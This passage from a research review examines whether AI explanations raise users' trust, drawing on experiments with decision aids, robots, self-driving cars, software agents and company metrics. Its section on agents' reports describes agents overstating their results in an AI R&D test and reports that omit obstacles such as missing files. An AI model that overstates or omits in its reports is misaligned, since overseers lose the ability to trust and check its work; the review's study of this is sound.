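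In another of the five, about 70% of the pathologists and other professionals surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that saw no explanations. One study had only 2 participants and another only 10, and one didn't clearly report how many it had. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. The count of five out of ten is therefore weak evidence of how often explanations raise clinicians' trust.

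Trust and accuracy can also change separately. In one experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with marks on the image, but were no more confident in their diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues (2024) found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own melanoma diagnoses, compared with the AI's advice alone, but didn't detectably improve accuracy. A hospital that measured only trust would have kept the dermatologists' explanations and might have dropped the marks on the X-rays.

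There is good reason to expect only a weak link between trust and the quality of explanations. According to Lee and See, people base trust on a system's performance (what it has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Explanations mostly concern the process. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints and explained in detail how it had calculated them. The residents appreciated the detail, but trusted the tool mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

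### Better explanations

To test whether explanation quality affects trust, researchers have to vary the explanation and keep the system the same. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to judge whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with an automatic classifier's verdicts. The classifier's accuracy was about 97%, 76% or 3%. Some people saw only the verdicts. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random.

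The researchers checked that the real highlights were faithful by giving the classifiers only the four highlighted words. With the real highlights, the verdict matched the full tweet's verdict at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for the random ones. The table shows 286 people's average reported trust, out of 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
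|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations did not raise reported trust in any row. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust significantly and faithful ones left it unchanged. With the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered it. Quality therefore mattered in only one of three cases, where faithful explanations avoided the loss of trust that random ones caused.

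With the 97% classifier, people's behavior differed from the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. People did this in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with no explanation. Those who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the hardest to mislead. The percentages are rough because this classifier made at most about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets and each group had only about 30 people. But they suggest that a faithful explanation can increase overreliance without increasing reported trust.

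Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a similar pattern with photographs. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs, with either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. Some saw highlights on distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, some saw highlights on background or plain fur, and some saw none. The students then estimated the system's accuracy and predicted whether it would label each of 50 new pictures correctly.

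Students who saw the senseless highlights rated the system as less accurate than students who saw no highlights, although its record was the same for both groups. Students who saw sensible highlights rated it no higher than those who saw none. The experiment measured perceived accuracy, which probably affects trust but isn't the same thing.

It also tested convincingness rather than faithfulness, because the researchers drew the highlights by hand and there was no real classifier. A real system might well identify dogs by the grass behind them. A faithful explanation would then highlight the grass, and people would trust the system less. Nourani and colleagues treat the students' lower estimates as a mistake, which is right for the 40 pictures the students had seen. For new pictures, the students' doubts seem more reasonable, since a system that relies on grass would probably fail on a dog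 indoors.

These results fit the theory of Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that an explanation creates warranted trust only if it shows users how the system really reasons and they find that its reasoning matches their idea of good reasoning. A faithful explanation of strange reasoning should therefore lower trust. This happened in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, where few law students trusted the system after seeing its real rules.

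People may also be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful unless they have something to compare it with. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that when people could compare several answers from a language model, explanations raised their trust in the answers, and that trust depended on whether the explanations were faithful. When people saw each answer alone, they trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones. The bank's reviewers also see one explanation at a time.

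A detailed explanation can raise trust less than a short one. Kizilcec (2016) studied students whose grades were given by other students and then adjusted by an algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they had expected trusted the process less, but a short explanation of it restored some of their trust. A fuller explanation that included the underlying scores did not have this effect.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Trust Me on This* (2026), an experiment that made comparison easy. Łajewska and Balog showed crowd workers two AI-written answers to the same question, one that drew on relevant sources and one that either covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. The workers said which they trusted more, then saw truthful explanations of both answers and chose again.

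Before seeing explanations, people trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. Afterwards, they did so in 165. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one, so at least 12 of the 81 additional choices of the better answer came from people who had preferred neither. Explanations that linked each statement to a source caused the most switches (27), followed by lists of supporting passages (23) and notes on which topics an answer had left out (19).

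Many of these explanations were warnings. Some described the worse answer as having "no traceable origin", and others listed points it might have missed. Even so, people did not prefer the better answer in 135 of 300 comparisons. Their comments show that they often favoured an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Some reasonably dismissed the sources on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

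The experiment had only 21 workers, and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the figures depend heavily on a few people. The results show that truthful information can move trust towards better answers. But every explanation in the study was truthful, so the experiment could not test whether people trust faithful explanations more than unfaithful ones.

### The system's reliability

Trust depends more clearly on how well the system performs. In the tweet experiment, people trusted every version of the 97% classifier more than any version of the 76% classifier, and every version of the 76% classifier more than any version of the 3% one. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) compared the effects of the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary, observed accuracy affected trust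 more.

But trust changes much less than performance does, which Lee and See call poor resolution. When there were no explanations, accuracy fell by 94 percentage points between the best and worst tweet classifiers, while trust fell by only one point out of 5. Part of the reason is that the questionnaire includes questions about users' general attitude to automation, which shouldn't depend on one classifier.

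People also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, though it was just as predictable. It had learned from reversed labels, so anyone could have classified 97% of the tweets correctly by reversing its answers.

The same data allow a rough version of Jacovi and colleagues' test, because the researchers changed the system's accuracy both with and without explanations. When accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, trust fell by 0.4 points among people who saw no explanation and by 0.1 among those who saw faithful highlights. Faithful explanations seem to have made trust less sensitive to accuracy, the opposite of what a company would want. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations made trust follow accuracy more closely.

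Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied trust in individual recommendations. They had 218 people rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance, using the applicants' CVs and a system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how experience, grades and other facts had affected each score.

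People trusted the accurate scores 0.44 points more on a five-point scale. Statistically, their expectations accounted for this whole difference, because people trusted a score less when it differed from what they had expected. A system could therefore lose trust by being right about an applicant whom the user has misjudged, and keep it by making the same mistakes as the user. The researchers gave expectations this central role only after preregistering the study, so the finding needs further testing.

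People who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although the explanations should have made those scores easy to spot. In one case, the bar chart showed an applicant's grades and English counting heavily against them, while the CV showed above-average grades and fluent English. With accurate scores, explanations made little difference. People with explanations also felt they understood the system better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), so the charts may have reassured them without prompting them to check the CV.

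Telling users how confident the system is seems to work better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed a system more when it displayed high confidence in a prediction and less when it displayed low confidence. Explanations of individual predictions had no such effect. But better calibration did not make decisions more accurate, perhaps because people had too little information that the system lacked. Steyvers and colleagues found similar results when they matched the wording of a language model's explanations to its confidence.

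Users need to know how likely the advice is to be right. A confidence score shows them this directly, while a list of influential facts leaves them to work it out. The score is only useful if it is accurate, though, because a system that gives high scores to its mistakes would mislead users in the cases where they most need a warning.

Averages also hide differences between people. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed a lot as automation got better or worse, while others' hardly changed. People inclined to trust aren't necessarily careless. In one experiment, those who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

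### When explanations should lower trust

Several researchers reject increasing trust as a goal for explanations, though companies usually hope for it. Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, argue that readable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that the purpose of these models is to let users decide which is appropriate. Kästner and colleagues (2021) conclude that engineers should aim mainly for trustworthiness, since explanations don't reliably produce trust. Jacovi and colleagues include increasing distrust of untrustworthy systems among the proper aims of explainable AI.

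However, good advice is wasted if nobody uses it. If the bank's reviewer ignored the system, she would get 64 of 100 applications right, while the system gets 80. Such distrust may be common, since Berger and colleagues found that people were generally too reluctant to take advice. Raising trust is a legitimate aim when it starts out too low.

Both sides can accept calibrated trust as the goal, but they may still disagree about a reliable system with odd reasons. Suppose that the system correctly identifies risky applicants from a pattern in their cash withdrawals, and that reviewers find this absurd. If the bank replaced the explanation with a more conventional one, they would accept more good advice. They would also have no way to notice if the pattern stopped predicting defaults. It would be better to show them the real reason together with its record, for example that 90% of past refusals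 based on this pattern had proved correct in a trial. (The bank would need to have approved some of these applicants to find out.)

None of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed tried to establish how much clinicians should trust an AI. For a single kind of decision, a reasonable target is for users' estimate of how often the advice is right to match how often it is right. How much they should rely on the advice also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The reviewer might trust the advice equally on a small loan and a large one, but have good reason to check it only on the large one.

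## Trust in robots, self-driving cars and software agents that explain themselves

When a bank's system only advises on loans, a reviewer can check a large loan before it is approved or refused. If the bank lets the system decide on its own under her supervision, she must choose whether to leave it alone, watch it and step in when something looks wrong, or go back to deciding the loans herself. Someone in a self-driving car has the same choice but may have only a second to make it.

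A system that gives advice waits for the user to decide, but one that acts on its own goes ahead unless the user stops it. If she doesn't stop it, the record doesn't show whether she trusted the system, was looking at her phone or reacted too slowly, so reliance is even weaker evidence of trust than it is for advice.

The timing of an explanation also matters more. Suppose the system makes a mistake in a share q of its actions, each mistake costs L, and someone who watches stops a share d of the mistakes in time. Watching then pays if it costs less per action than

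q × d × L

If 2% of a system's actions are mistakes, each mistake costs £500 and a user who watches stops 60% of them, watching is worth up to £6 per action. An explanation before the action can raise the share of mistakes the user stops, because she has longer to notice a problem. An explanation afterwards is too late to stop the mistake, but it may help her repair the damage or decide whether to delegate next time. Whenever it is given, an explanation that makes the system look more reliable lowers her estimate of how often it makes mistakes, and she may stop watching.

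### Delegation and intervention as measures of trust

Researchers can measure trust in a robot, self-driving car or software agent by which tasks people hand over to it and which they take back. Freedy and colleagues (2007) also scored whether giving a robot control was a good decision, given its past behaviour and the risk.

A count of interventions, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the person was right to step in. Suppose a supervisor watches 200 actions, 20 of which are mistakes. Without explanations, she steps in 30 times and stops 10 of the mistakes. With explanations, she steps in 12 times and stops 4. Her trust may have grown, but she now stops 20% of the mistakes instead of 50%, while the share of good actions she interrupts has fallen only from 11% to 4%.

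Attention is another possible measure of trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people a second task while they supervised a robot. An explanation of the robot's behaviour had an effect at first, but it faded over repeated trials. Participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes in trust.

In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 licensed drivers chose an action in simulated driving scenarios and then rated their trust in the car, so researchers can compare the drivers' choices with the trust they reported.

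### Robots: excuses and warnings

People can lose trust in a machine after a few errors even if it is reliable overall. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. This explanation increased trust, but it was the same for every photograph, so it did little to help students decide which answers to doubt. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compare the explanation to an excuse for an unreliable machine.

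Their own experiment used explanations that changed from case to case. Each participant searched buildings in a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. Protective gear took time to put on, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to start again. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera that missed some gunmen, and it was wrong about one time in six.

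Some people received only the robot's verdict. Others also saw its confidence in the verdict (such as 78%), or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had each detected. The table shows the results for the 140 people included in the analysis. The two rows on following recommendations are estimates from the published averages, assuming that one sixth of the faulty robot's recommendations were wrong in every group.

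| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the faultless robot's ability, of 7 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Trust in the faulty robot's ability, of 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: right recommendations followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Faulty robot: wrong recommendations followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

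When the robots gave only a verdict, people trusted the faultless one about two points more than the faulty one. With explanations, this gap shrank to half a point or less. The explanations did harm if judged by whether trust falls when a system gets worse. Yet people's decisions improved greatly, and their discernment rose from about 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

Both results make sense if people were rating the robot together with its explanations. A robot that is wrong one time in six is much more useful if its confidence drops when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A single rating of the robot's ability can't show whether people trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong, so researchers should also ask how much people trust individual recommendations.

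The faulty robot's mistakes were unusually easy to spot because only its camera failed. Its microphone could still pick up hostile voices, and the conflict between the two sensors lowered the robot's confidence in just the cases where it was wrong. A system whose sensors all failed in the same way could be wrong with high confidence. People who saw only the confidence figure also felt they understood the faulty robot's decision-making much better than people who saw only the verdict (5.51 out of 7, against 3.66). But they could not have learned from the figure how the robot worked or that its camera needed repair.

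For the faultless robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust or decisions. They could do little to improve decisions, since people already made 93.4% of them correctly with the verdict alone.

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps, and varied the explanations people saw of its actions. A planner chose a sequence of steps such as grasp, push and twist, and a second model predicted the next step from the forces on the gripper. Each of 150 people watched one successful attempt and one failure. One group saw the plan as it unfolded, another saw a live picture of the forces, and a third saw both. A fourth group read a short summary after each attempt, and a fifth saw no explanation.

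People trusted the robot more when they saw the live plan, with or without the forces, than when they read the summary or saw no explanation. Seeing only the forces did not detectably raise trust, though the model that used them contributed more than the planner to opening the hardest bottle. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that best foster trust need not be those that contribute most to its performance.

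This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Across all five bottles, the planner and the force model performed about equally well alone (p = 0.72). The robot worked best with both, and people who saw both displays trusted it most. The differences in trust are also uncertain, because their p-values of 0.019 to 0.030 would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the ten possible comparisons between groups.

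People who read the summary predicted the robot's next moves in a new video better than people who saw no explanation, so they had apparently learned something about how it worked. They didn't trust the robot more, but that isn't a failure, since everyone watched the same robot and higher trust was not necessarily more accurate. The summary differed from the live plan in both timing and detail, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered for trust.

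### Cars: what to explain, and when

In a self-driving car, the timing of an explanation may decide whether it helps. *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* (University of Michigan, 2019) describes a driving study in which the car either explained its plan before acting, explained afterwards, acted without explanation or asked the driver's permission. Explanations promoted trust only when they came before the action, although the researchers had expected more information to produce more trust.

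The content of an early warning matters too. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put 64 students in a simulated car that braked by itself to avoid collisions. About a second before it braked, some drivers heard how the car was about to act ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and the rest heard no message.

Drivers who heard why the car was braking rated it more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Those who heard only how it was acting ("Car is braking") steered worst, leaving the road edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues think drivers who heard only "Car is braking" assumed the car was in charge and became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but also had more negative feelings,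 including anxiety, so a carmaker that chose messages by how drivers felt would reject the combination.

The study had only 16 drivers per group, and road-edge excursions were the only one of six safety measures that differed significantly, so the result could be a fluke. Still, it illustrates a danger specific to systems that share control. An accurate message about one function can make people rely on the system for another function that it doesn't perform.

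A car can also lose passengers' goodwill by talking too much. *When2Talk* (2026) asks passengers whether each message was useful, whether it interrupted them and whether they trusted the car's decision about communicating. Its trust score averages ratings of confidence, reliability and trustworthiness, all about the car's communication. A car could score well by staying quiet at the right moments even if it drove badly, so this score can't replace a measure of trust in the driving.

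### Good driving with wrong explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested whether trust in a car depends on the quality of its explanations. Their 232 participants, mostly young, watched short simulated drives. Each drive had three versions, with identical, lawful driving but different explanations. In one drive, the car slowed for a pedestrian. In the first version, it correctly said that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third, it also gave the wrong action, saying that it was merging right.

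| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the versions was well beyond what chance would explain. These results are much clearer evidence that trust follows the quality of explanations than those from the experiments with decision aids, probably because everyone could check the explanations against the road. Someone who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian knows at once that something is wrong, whereas someone who reads that a loan system relied on an applicant's debts can't check the claim.

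Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving itself as worse when only the explanation had changed, but this may be a reasonable inference. If the car's software really took the pedestrian for a cyclist, the explanation was faithful and revealed a fault that could matter later in the drive. If a separate program wrote the explanation and got it wrong, the driving might be sound. Passengers can't tell which is true, but their confidence fell by about another half point when acting on the wrong description would have caused an accident.

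The experiment probably exaggerates how readily passengers notice errors, because each person saw all three versions of the same drive and could compare them. Nobody was in a moving car or could take control. Every version included explanations, so the study can't show whether correct ones raised trust compared with none. Even when the explanations were correct and the car had just driven faultlessly, people said they would take control in nearly two thirds of cases.

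### Full, contrastive and absent explanations

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares agents' explanations with no explanation. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that chooses actions using explicit goals, facts and preferences, so software can read its reasons directly from its design. There is much less doubt about whether its explanations are faithful than there is with a language model.

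Complete explanations are long. In Winikoff's example, an agent needs a staff card to fetch coffee from a kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, it gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office (where there is another coffee machine), it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. A contrastive explanation covers only why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, so it needs just two of these reasons: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

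Winikoff randomly assigned people to full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 in each group after exclusions. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. Median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only just. People who saw no explanation fell in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, which doesn't change the order.)

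People who read explanations also rated their quality, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the full and contrastive versions in any of the six situations, even where trust did. The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference in quality, or reading a long answer may have lowered people's trust in the system without making them think the answer was worse.

In two situations, people who saw no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. Another possibility is that six reasons give a reader more to disagree with. Such disagreement could be useful if the system were sometimes wrong, but Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations help people recognise bad actions.

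Short explanations can also leave out information people want. In one situation, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but not that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they wanted to know about the pancake's readiness. Letting users name the alternative they have in mind would avoid this problem.

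### Agents that report on their own work

A language-model agent can work for hours on software or research and then write a report. The user hasn't watched the work and may never read the files, so she relies on the report as the explanation. To be faithful, the report must accurately describe what the agent did and achieved, as well as its reasons.

Such a report can overstate what the agent achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

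A reader could catch the overstatement only by comparing the write-up with the measured gain. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) were unusually well placed to make such checks. Agents spent six days on questions from two unpublished papers, and the reviewers had written those papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. A manager who knew less about the subject might have been impressed by working code and a finished manuscript.

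Reports can also mislead by omission. Suppose the bank asks an agent to check 500 loan files for errors, and 20 are missing. A report that the agent found no errors could be true of the 480 files it opened. A manager would probably accept the report quickly and trust it, so it would score well on every measure based on her reaction, despite the omission.

How far a user should trust a clean report, one that mentions no obstacle, depends on how often the agent meets obstacles and how often it reports them. If it meets obstacles in 20 of 100 jobs and reports 12 of them, 88 reports are clean, but 8 of those (9%) leave out an obstacle. A more capable agent might meet obstacles in only 5 jobs and report just 1. It reports a smaller share of its obstacles (20% rather than 60%), yet only 4 of its 99 clean reports (4%) leave one out. Suppliers should therefore publish both rates. A customer can measure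 the second by removing a few files the agent needs and checking whether its reports mention that they are missing.

### What carries over from decision aids

Results about showing users a system's confidence seem likely to carry over from decision aids to systems that act. People made better use of both decision aids and Wang and colleagues' robot when they knew the system's confidence in each answer.

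People trust unfaithful explanations unless they have something to compare them with, and this finding probably applies to robots, cars and software agents too. Kaufman and colleagues' participants could compare the explanation with the road, and they judged errors harshly. A manager reading an agent's report usually can't see the work, so her position is more like that of the bank's reviewer than that of a passenger.

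The meta-analytic estimate that explanations improve decisions by 0.09 standard deviations doesn't apply directly to these systems. It comes from tasks in which people made every decision themselves, so it doesn't capture any gain from stepping in sooner or loss from failing to watch. Designs that slow people down also need rethinking. A 30-second wait would be useless in a braking car but would add little delay after an agent has worked for six hours. A manager could write down what she expects the agent to find before opening its report, much as participants in some experiments gave their own answer before seeing advice, though this needs testing with agents.

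It is harder to predict how trust in software agents' reports develops. Wang and colleagues' participants learned whether the robot was right as soon as they entered a building, but a manager may not discover for weeks, if ever, that an agent's report left out an obstacle. Epoch AI's test examined what agents write, not whether readers trust it. The robot and car experiments can't show this either, because their participants watched the system or read about its actions one at a time.

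Researchers could test directly whether trust follows the quality of explanations by giving managers different reports on the same finished job, some mentioning an obstacle and others omitting it. They could then ask how much the managers trust the agent, and record how much of its work the managers check and whether they give it the next job. If trust follows quality, managers who read the more complete reports should trust the agent more. They seem at least as likely to trust it less, because a report that lists a missing file makes the work look worse.

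## How companies measure explanations

A company already has figures that cost much less than an experiment of this kind. Its software logs how often staff accept or override recommendations and how long each case takes. Staff surveys provide ratings of satisfaction and trust, and the customer service department counts complaints and appeals.

### What counts as success

Each of these figures can improve while decisions get worse, and someone usually benefits from the improvement either way.

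| Measure | Who gains when it improves | How it can improve while decisions get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rises | The supplier, and the manager who chose the system | Staff accept more wrong advice along with the right |
| Overrides fall | Managers who want consistent decisions | Staff stop objecting, perhaps because each override requires a form |
| Handling time falls | The head of operations | Staff stop checking |
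| Satisfaction rises | The team that designed the explanations | The designers leave out awkward facts |
| Stated trust rises | The supplier and the project's sponsor | Confident wording reassures staff about a weak system |
| Complaints and appeals fall | The legal and customer service departments | Customers don't learn that they have grounds for complaint |

Such figures can mislead customers even when the supplier is honest. The supplier sees usage every day, but losses on bad loans appear years later in another department's accounts. If the supplier's contract and the project manager's bonus both depend on adoption, neither has much reason to look for those losses.

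Suppliers' advice can encourage companies to judge explanations by how much they raise trust. Workday's *What is explainable AI?*, guidance from a company that sells personnel and finance software, treats rising trust and confidence as a sign of success, because users are then more likely to act on what the system tells them. It treats a low score as a sign that trust is still a problem, but no score would count as too much trust. The guidance also suggests asking whether users interpret explanations correctly and whether explanations help to find and fix weaknesses in the model. These are better questions, but neither would show whether users trust the system more when it is right.

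Buyers seem to value explanations highly. Sage, which sells accounting software, surveyed over 2,000 senior finance decision-makers for a white paper published by the research firm IDC. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't explain its answers, and that more than half of the organisations would pay extra to see how a system reached its decisions.

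A company with an interest in the answer collected these statements about a hypothetical purchase. Preferring the tool that explains itself could also lead to more errors. On 10,000 invoices, the rejected tool would make 100 errors, while one that explained itself but was right only 97% of the time would make 300. Staff would have to catch 200 of those, without adding any of their own, to match the rejected tool. Refusing the more accurate tool can still make sense, for example if an auditor wants a reason for every entry.

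Sage's survey also found that finance staff spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, checking and defending AI output. A product that cut this to three hours would be easy to sell. The time saved would be worthwhile if the explanations made the underlying records easier to find, but not if staff had just stopped looking at them.

*A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose explanations using staff opinion. Staff at a large maker of car electronics rated several kinds of explanation for a model used in its supply chain, and a formula combined their ratings of trust and satisfaction into a single score for each kind. The researchers rightly complain that evaluations seldom involve real work. Of the 14 earlier papers they list, only two used a real business task, both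 in finance. But because their own score is based on trust and satisfaction, it would favour whichever explanation made staff most comfortable with a forecast, even a bad one.

Two experiments show how easily such figures rise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers' average trust was 3.41 with little or no explanation and 3.99 with full explanations tied to specific changes in the code. By Workday's measure, this is a success. To learn whether the engineers also reviewed code better, their employer would have to count the bugs they caught and the good code they rejected.

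*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports the other experiment. In one phase, the researchers told participants that they had a crucial piece of information the AI lacked, which gave them a good reason to disagree with it. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. A company would record this as a gain of about four points in adoption, though the AI's reasoning still left out the crucial fact.

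### Overrides and appeals

Override rates also depend on factors unrelated to explanations, such as workload. The fashion retailer Zara gives managers recommended prices for its sales campaigns. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. If Zara had introduced explanations just before a quiet month, overrides would probably have fallen even if the explanations had no effect.

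Zara got managers to follow the tool more by showing them clearer feedback on their actual revenue. The effect was strongest among managers who had overridden the tool most. Unlike a list of reasons for each price, such feedback lets people find out whether their overrides increase revenue.

A company can also measure how overrides affect its commercial performance. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products and managers can intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues measured the effect of these interventions in two field experiments. Without this kind of measurement, a company that knows its override rate can't tell whether it should want fewer overrides or more.

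Appeals are harder to interpret, because the customers or litigants who make them may not know whether they have a case. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations also raised confidence in the process's reliability from 2.82 to 4.22.

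The general account of how the AI worked therefore had most of the effect (0.80 points, against 0.93), although a litigant can't use it to judge whether her own ruling was sound. The researchers attribute most of the link between explanations and trust to people's feeling that the court respected them. Feeling respected has some value in itself, and hopeless appeals waste everyone's time and money. But the fall in appeals that the researchers report covers unfavourable rulings as a whole, and some unfavourable rulings are wrong.

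Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 200 of them by mistake, and every appeal against a mistaken refusal succeeds. The table compares explanations that mainly soothe people with explanations that help them see whether the bank got their facts right.

| | No explanation | Soothing explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against mistaken refusals, of 200 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
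| Appeals against correct refusals, of 800 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| All appeals | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 140 | 160 | 120 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a third. To tell them apart, the bank would have to record how many appeals succeed and recheck a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

Justice systems may not be collecting such figures. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026) reviews evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. According to Jones's *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026), the review found that organisations assess AI systems by operational efficiency, not by whether they help people deal with their legal problems.

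### Evidence from workplaces

The most favourable workplace result comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI system's quality score for the board being inspected. Some also saw a heatmap that marked possible defects in colour. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the AI score alone or the score and a heatmap.

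| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Discernment | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
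| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound items people passed and the share of faulty items they caught, so nobody can score well by passing everything. The discernment figures can be calculated from the two rows above them.

In the factory, heatmaps helped workers follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, and took no extra time. The published rates imply that workers who saw only the score judged about 187 of the 200 boards correctly, compared with about 195 for the AI alone and about 197 for workers with heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps found no more defects than the AI alone, so nearly all of their advantage over it came from rejecting fewer sound boards.

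The accuracy figures also imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers who saw the score alone therefore accepted a wrong prediction about 15 times in 110, and those with heatmaps did so 4 times in 130. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on the same five pictures, and another five might have been harder to judge. Defects were also more common than in ordinary production, which may have made the workers more watchful.

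With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, and their discernment hardly changed. The heatmaps seem mainly to have made them more willing to accept the AI's predictions. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images, and radiologists who saw only its score had rejected more than a quarter of its correct predictions. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have done harm.

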